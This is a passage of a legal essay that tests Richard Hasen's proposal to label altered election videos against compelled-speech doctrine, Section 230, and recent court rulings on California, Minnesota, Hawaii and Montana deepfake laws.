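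Hasen's use of *Zauderer* fits awkwardly with his opposition to must-carry laws, which force platforms to carry speech they would rather remove. In his 2022 reply to the symposium on his book, he wrote that the government has no more right to tell Twitter which politicians to carry than to tell Fox News or the New York Times. But if Twitter resembles a newspaper, it is harder to treat a required label on its feed like a required disclosure in a lawyer's ad. His proposal also covers "other websites with large numbers of users," which as worded could include the Times's site.

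The Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives some support to both sides. Florida and Texas had restricted how large platforms moderate posts and required them to explain their decisions to users. Kagan's majority opinion treated the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube as the companies' own expression and listed labeling posts among their editorial choices, which helps anyone who challenges a mandatory label. But in a part of the opinion that six Justices joined, Kagan cited *Zauderer* and told the lower courts to ask whether the required explanations would "unduly burden expression." Platforms can therefore be required to make some disclosures even when they act as editors.

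An analysis in Just Security concluded that the majority wanted courts to be more deferential toward factual disclosure rules. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had urged the Court against such deference. In *My Amicus Brief in Moody v. NetChoice and NetChoice v. Paxton* (2023), he warned that extending *Zauderer* to editorial decisions would give "censorship-minded regulators" new opportunities. The Court did not settle the matter, and it sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

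Hasen's label also differs from the explanations in *Moody*, which a platform would give to one user about its own decision. The label would tell every viewer something about another person's clip. Judges might find it less intrusive than the explanations because it reveals nothing about how the platform edits, or more intrusive because it changes what everyone sees in the feed.

The detector's mistakes also matter under *Zauderer*, which covers factual disclosures, because a label that calls a genuine clip altered is false. The Court noted that people upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 720,000 hours a day. If nearly all of it were genuine, a 2% error rate would falsely label about 14,000 hours of video each day. A judge could reasonably question whether a rule with that result requires factual disclosures.

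### When almost everything is altered

Hasen's exclusion for cropping and color correction made sense when most other changes took deliberate effort. AI tools now remove background noise, dub speech and fill in scenery. If campaigns use them in most of their videos, voters will learn little from an "altered" label about whether the candidate really said the words. A video can also mix real and fake material. Stewart and Littau describe a 2023 video in which Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign placed apparently AI-made images of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci among genuine ones. Viewers could not tell from one label on the whole video which images to doubt.

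California has tried to make a finer distinction. Its AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, requires AI companies to embed hidden information about origin, called provenance data, in the images, video and audio their systems produce. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), an amendment called SB 1000 excludes "minor modifications" such as cropping, resizing and color changes. Until 2029, the amendment also exempts AI systems designed mainly as assistive technology. Disability Rights California had pointed out that people with conditions such as ALS use AI voices in place of their own, so a label could wrongly suggest that their words were fake.

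The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) comes closest to Hasen's platform duty. As passed, it requires platforms with more than 2 million monthly users, starting January 1, 2027, to check for provenance data and show users when the data reliably indicates that AI generated or substantially altered a file. Users would also be able to see the name of the AI system or camera involved, which tells them more than the word "altered" alone. But platforms do not have to find fakes that carry no provenance data, which are the kind a careful forger would post.

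Marks are also easy to lose and possible to fake. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) analysis, a screenshot or file compression can strip a watermark, and someone can run a real image through an AI system and get it back unchanged except for a mark identifying it as AI-made. A politician's supporters could do this to discredit a damaging photograph. From 2028, AB 853 will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer marks for genuine recordings, which could help a witness prove where a video came from.

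Early results with AI companies' marks are poor. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots did not check for the digital labels that California now requires. This does not show how well Hasen's law would work, because platforms would use other detectors, but a hidden mark does not help people whose software does not check for it. Visible marks are also becoming less common. In his article on the midterms, Ahmed reported that Google's Gemini stopped putting a visible watermark on its images between the spring and October. SB 1000 also dropped the requirement that AI companies offer users a visible label.

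Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote SB 1000, warned that visible labels imply that unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. He cited no experiment showing that viewers draw those conclusions. If they do, a label on a harmless AI-edited ad could make voters distrust it, and an unmarked forgery would look more believable.

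## How state deepfake laws have fared in court

Few states had laws on election deepfakes when Hasen gave his 2019 lecture. By late 2026, 31 or 33 did, depending on the published count. The counts may differ only because they were made on different dates or included different kinds of laws. Most of these laws allow people to share deepfakes of candidates if they are labeled. A few, including those of Minnesota and Texas, ban some election deepfakes outright. The fullest court rulings so far concern two laws California passed in 2024, AB 2839, which applied to people who share deepfakes, and AB 2655, which applied to platforms.

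### What AB 2839 prohibited

AB 2839 made it unlawful to distribute "materially deceptive" election material knowingly and with malice. The term covered digitally created or altered audio or visual media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. The main provision applied to fakes of a candidate that were "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. Other provisions applied to fakes of officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in the result by deceiving people. The law was in force for 120 days before an election and, except for fakes of candidates, for 60 days afterward. Anyone who received such material could sue whoever distributed it.

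AB 2839 let candidates post fakes of themselves and let anyone post satire, but only with a label. On a satirical video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. Most other people could have made a deceptive clip lawful under AB 730 by labeling it, but they could not under AB 2839, so the newer law was closer to a ban.

The lawsuit began with a mock campaign ad that Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr. Reagan," released on July 26, 2024. In it, an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." Kohls titled it a parody. Elon Musk shared it on X the same day, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in such an ad "should be illegal," and on September 17 he signed both bills. Kohls sued within minutes, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law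 Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by the lawyers who represent him.

### The October 2024 order

Two weeks later, Judge John Mendez stopped the state from enforcing almost all of AB 2839 while the case continued. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), he applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech about elections and sorted it by whether it was true. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections but thought the state could protect them in less restrictive ways, since people could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement, and counterspeech could answer other fakes.

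California had compared AB 2839 to defamation law. Mendez replied that the new law did not require actual harm and extended to a candidate's "electoral prospects," which he found too vague to measure. He thought even AI-generated estimates of voter turnout might count as undermining confidence in an election.

His reliance on *Sullivan* is less convincing. He cited it in writing that the First Amendment protects even deliberate lies about the government. But *Sullivan* still allowed individual officials to sue over knowing falsehoods about themselves, and the main provision of AB 2839 concerned fakes of individual candidates.

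Mendez also held that the satire label was compelled speech. The required text would have filled the whole frame of Kohls's video. He thought a label that drowned out the message would fail even the easier tests courts use for commercial and campaign disclosures. But he wrote that labeling requirements, "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster."

Mendez left one disclosure requirement in force. AB 2839 required audio-only recordings to include a spoken disclosure at the beginning, at the end, and every two minutes in between. Neither side had specifically raised this rule, and he found it reasonable on its face.

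### The August 2025 judgment

The Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humor, later joined the case. Mendez ruled for all three on August 29, 2025, in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. He now found that the law discriminated by viewpoint and speaker as well as by content. It could prohibit a fake that made a candidate look bad but not an equally deceptive one that made her look good. Broadcasters, and candidates posting fakes of themselves, could comply by adding a label in cases where others could not.

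He also objected that AB 2839 let almost anyone who saw the clip sue, whereas defamation law gives a claim to the person harmed. He wrote that this let nearly any viewer act as a "censorship czar."

Mendez suggested several narrower laws. Citing an article by Volokh, he said California could ban only demonstrably false statements about the time, place or manner of voting. That is close to the ban on false election speech that Hasen wants. Mendez said the state could also limit lawsuits to candidates who had suffered harm, or pay for public education about AI.

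The law was also vague. Mendez imagined a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders. It might please her supporters and repel other voters, so nobody could say in advance whether it would hurt her. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris parody broke the law, the lawyer took no position.

California tried to save the satire label by offering to drop the rule about text size. Mendez refused because, with the rest of the law gone, satirists would have to label their jokes while people who meant to deceive voters would not. For a similar reason, he also struck down the spoken disclosure he had spared in 2024, which applied to candidates portraying themselves. He found both rules too narrow because each applied to a few kinds of speaker rather than everyone who shares deceptive material. That leaves some room for a general labeling law, although he also wrote that a mandatory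 disclaimer on satire would "kill the joke," an objection that applies whatever the text size.

The judgment protects fewer people than the first order did. It bars California from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, Rickert and the Babylon Bee, and does not mention anyone else.

### The case for the law

California's defense of AB 2839 was stronger than its defeat might suggest. The law covered only people who acted knowingly and with malice, and only fakes that a reasonable person would believe were real. The state said this excluded satire like Kohls's, because satire is not presented as a real recording. But the state had earlier told Mendez that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real, which made the exclusion hard to rely on.

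The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that supported the state in court, compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and against using a person's likeness without permission. The comparison resembles Rebecca Green's argument that faking a candidate's words is a kind of fraud. If a law can stop someone from posing as an official, it isn't obvious why a cloned voice should have more protection. But EPIC acknowledged that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than those laws, a serious concession because strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored.

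The two sides' experts disagreed about counterspeech. California's expert said that deepfakes are "sticky" and that such misinformation spreads too fast for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the corrections that users write on X, and to Grok, the platform's chatbot, as fact-checking that already works on a large scale. Mendez sided with the plaintiffs, partly because the state had the burden of proof. Most chatbots failed to recognize AI-made media in the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, which gives some reason to doubt that chatbots can fact-check deepfakes.

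In his first order, Mendez quoted Justice Louis Brandeis's 1927 statement that the remedy for falsehood is more speech "if there be time to expose" it. The cloned Biden call went out two days before New Hampshire's primary, which left little time to expose it. A law limited to the last few days of a campaign would fit that concern better than California's 120-day law.

### Why the platform law fell

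AB 2655 was closer to Hasen's proposal because it put duties on platforms. It applied to those with at least a million users in California. When a user reported a deepfake, the platform had 36 hours to respond. If the clip met the law's definition, the platform had to remove it within 72 hours of the report or, for some kinds of material and at some times, label it. A candidate or official who disagreed with the platform's decision could go to court.

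X Corp., which runs X, and the video platform Rumble challenged AB 2655 under Section 230, a federal statute that bars anyone from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post and overrides inconsistent state laws. Mendez ruled for the companies on August 5, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025), and explained his reasons later that month. He reasoned that removing posts is something publishers do and that adding a label is "similar to editing posts," as quoted in the *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), which Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, filed for the challengers. Because Section 230 settled the matter, Mendez did not decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment.

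California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on September 19, 2025. The state argues that AB 2655 leaves platforms no editorial choice about the posts it covers, so a lawsuit would punish a company for breaking the law, not for a publishing decision. X Corp. answered that Section 230 protects every decision to edit, remove or post what users create, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. One weakness of the state's argument is that it would let a legislature get around Section 230 by ordering platforms to make a particular editorial decision.

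The two sides filed their main briefs, which concern AB 2655 and not AB 2839, between January and March 2026. The Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled yet. California has agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 protects. That agreement will end if the appeals court throws out Mendez's judgment, and a court would then have to decide the free speech claims.

### Minnesota, Hawaii and Montana

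Minnesota has so far kept its ban. The 2023 law bars people from sharing a deepfake in the 90 days before an election without the consent of the person shown, if they know or reasonably should know it is fake. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, sued in September 2024. In its defense, the state filed a declaration from the misinformation researcher Jeff Hancock that contained fabricated citations generated by AI, and the trial judge struck it from the case, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

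On February 9, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit refused to block Minnesota's law while the case continued. Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for an injunction, which weakened her claim that she needed one urgently, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court also agreed that Kohls lacked standing, meaning that he had not shown the law threatened him. X Corp. had the same problem in a separate suit, in which a judge denied it an early victory, as Weld (2025) reported in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*. The challenge continues, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). Minnesota can enforce its ban for now, but these rulings do not settle whether the ban is constitutional.

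The Babylon Bee won its challenge to Hawaii's Act 191, which prohibited people from recklessly distributing deceptive ads that risked harming a candidate or changing how people vote, unless the ads carried a disclaimer. Judge Shanlyn Park held the law unconstitutional on January 30, 2026, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026).

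The Montana case involved printed flyers in which a political committee, Accountability in State Government, had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates. Three candidates filed complaints under a 2025 state law, and the commissioner of political practices opened an investigation. He later said he would dismiss the complaints, but Judge Susan Watters let the committee's lawsuit continue. On September 16, 2026, she blocked the state from enforcing the law, though she too limited the order to the people who had sued. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a summary by a website that tracks such cases, reports reasons much like Mendez's. Watters found a compelling interest in protecting elections, but held that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored.

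Reporters described Montana's law differently. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, wrote that it prohibits using AI to misrepresent a candidate's position. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) described it as requiring disclaimers on negative ads. A law that forbids unlabeled deepfakes can fit either description, so counts of "bans" and "labeling laws" depend partly on who classifies them. A court can still block a law that is described as a labeling law.

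California, Hawaii and Montana are all in the Ninth Circuit, so their trial judges follow the precedents of the same appeals court, which has yet to review an election deepfake law under the First Amendment. Judges elsewhere could rule differently.

### How Hasen's label compares

Hasen does not seem to have commented on these rulings at length, so any account of how his plan would fare under them is inference. His proposed labeling law avoids most of what Mendez found wrong with AB 2839.

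| Mendez's objection to AB 2839 | Hasen's labeling law |
|---|---|
| It covered harmful fakes but not flattering ones | Labels both |
| It let some speakers use a label and not others | Labels altered clips whoever posts them |
| It depended on a guess about a candidate's prospects | Depends on whether someone altered the clip |
| It let almost any viewer sue for damages | Proposes no such lawsuits |
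| Its satire label could fill the screen | Requires one word |

His test would also require less of platforms. Rumble complained that under AB 2655 its staff would need to know what at least 866 candidates had and had not said. Under Hasen's rule they would need to know only whether a clip was altered. That is still difficult, but it doesn't require them to follow every campaign. One weakness is that his 2022 version covers clips of politicians. Mendez treated a law that applies to particular speech "because of the topic" as content-based, so a rule for altered clips of any subject would be safer.

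Satire is a harder case for Hasen's plan, which treats a label as harmless to parody. Mendez thought that even an accurate disclaimer could ruin a parody. The Harris video is a small test of this disagreement. MediaPost reported in March 2026 that it was still on YouTube, with a notice reading "altered or synthetic content." That is almost the label Hasen proposes, and the joke is still there. But YouTube is a private company, and a law requiring the same notice would raise the problem of compelled speech.

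The rulings weaken Hasen's reliance on *Zauderer*. Mendez wrote that even a pure transparency rule must survive strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech. He took this from *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision about reports that California demanded from social media companies. So Hasen's argument that platforms are businesses may not be enough. He could answer that those reports dealt with how companies moderate controversial speech, while the label "altered" states a simple fact about a clip.

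Section 230 is a more immediate obstacle to any state that wants to adopt Hasen's plan. If the Ninth Circuit agrees that adding a label is editing, states in its region could not make platforms label their users' posts. Congress could, because it can amend Section 230, and Hasen's suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission set the standard points to a federal law. The same ruling might threaten the duty that AB 853 will place on platforms in January 2027, though California could argue that showing provenance data already in a file is different from writing a label.

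States can still try requiring campaigns to disclose their use of AI. A separate California law, which requires candidates and political committees to disclose substantial use of AI in their ads, remained on the books in October 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). Such a law may be easier to defend because courts are used to disclosure rules for campaigns, but it would not cover anonymous forgers.
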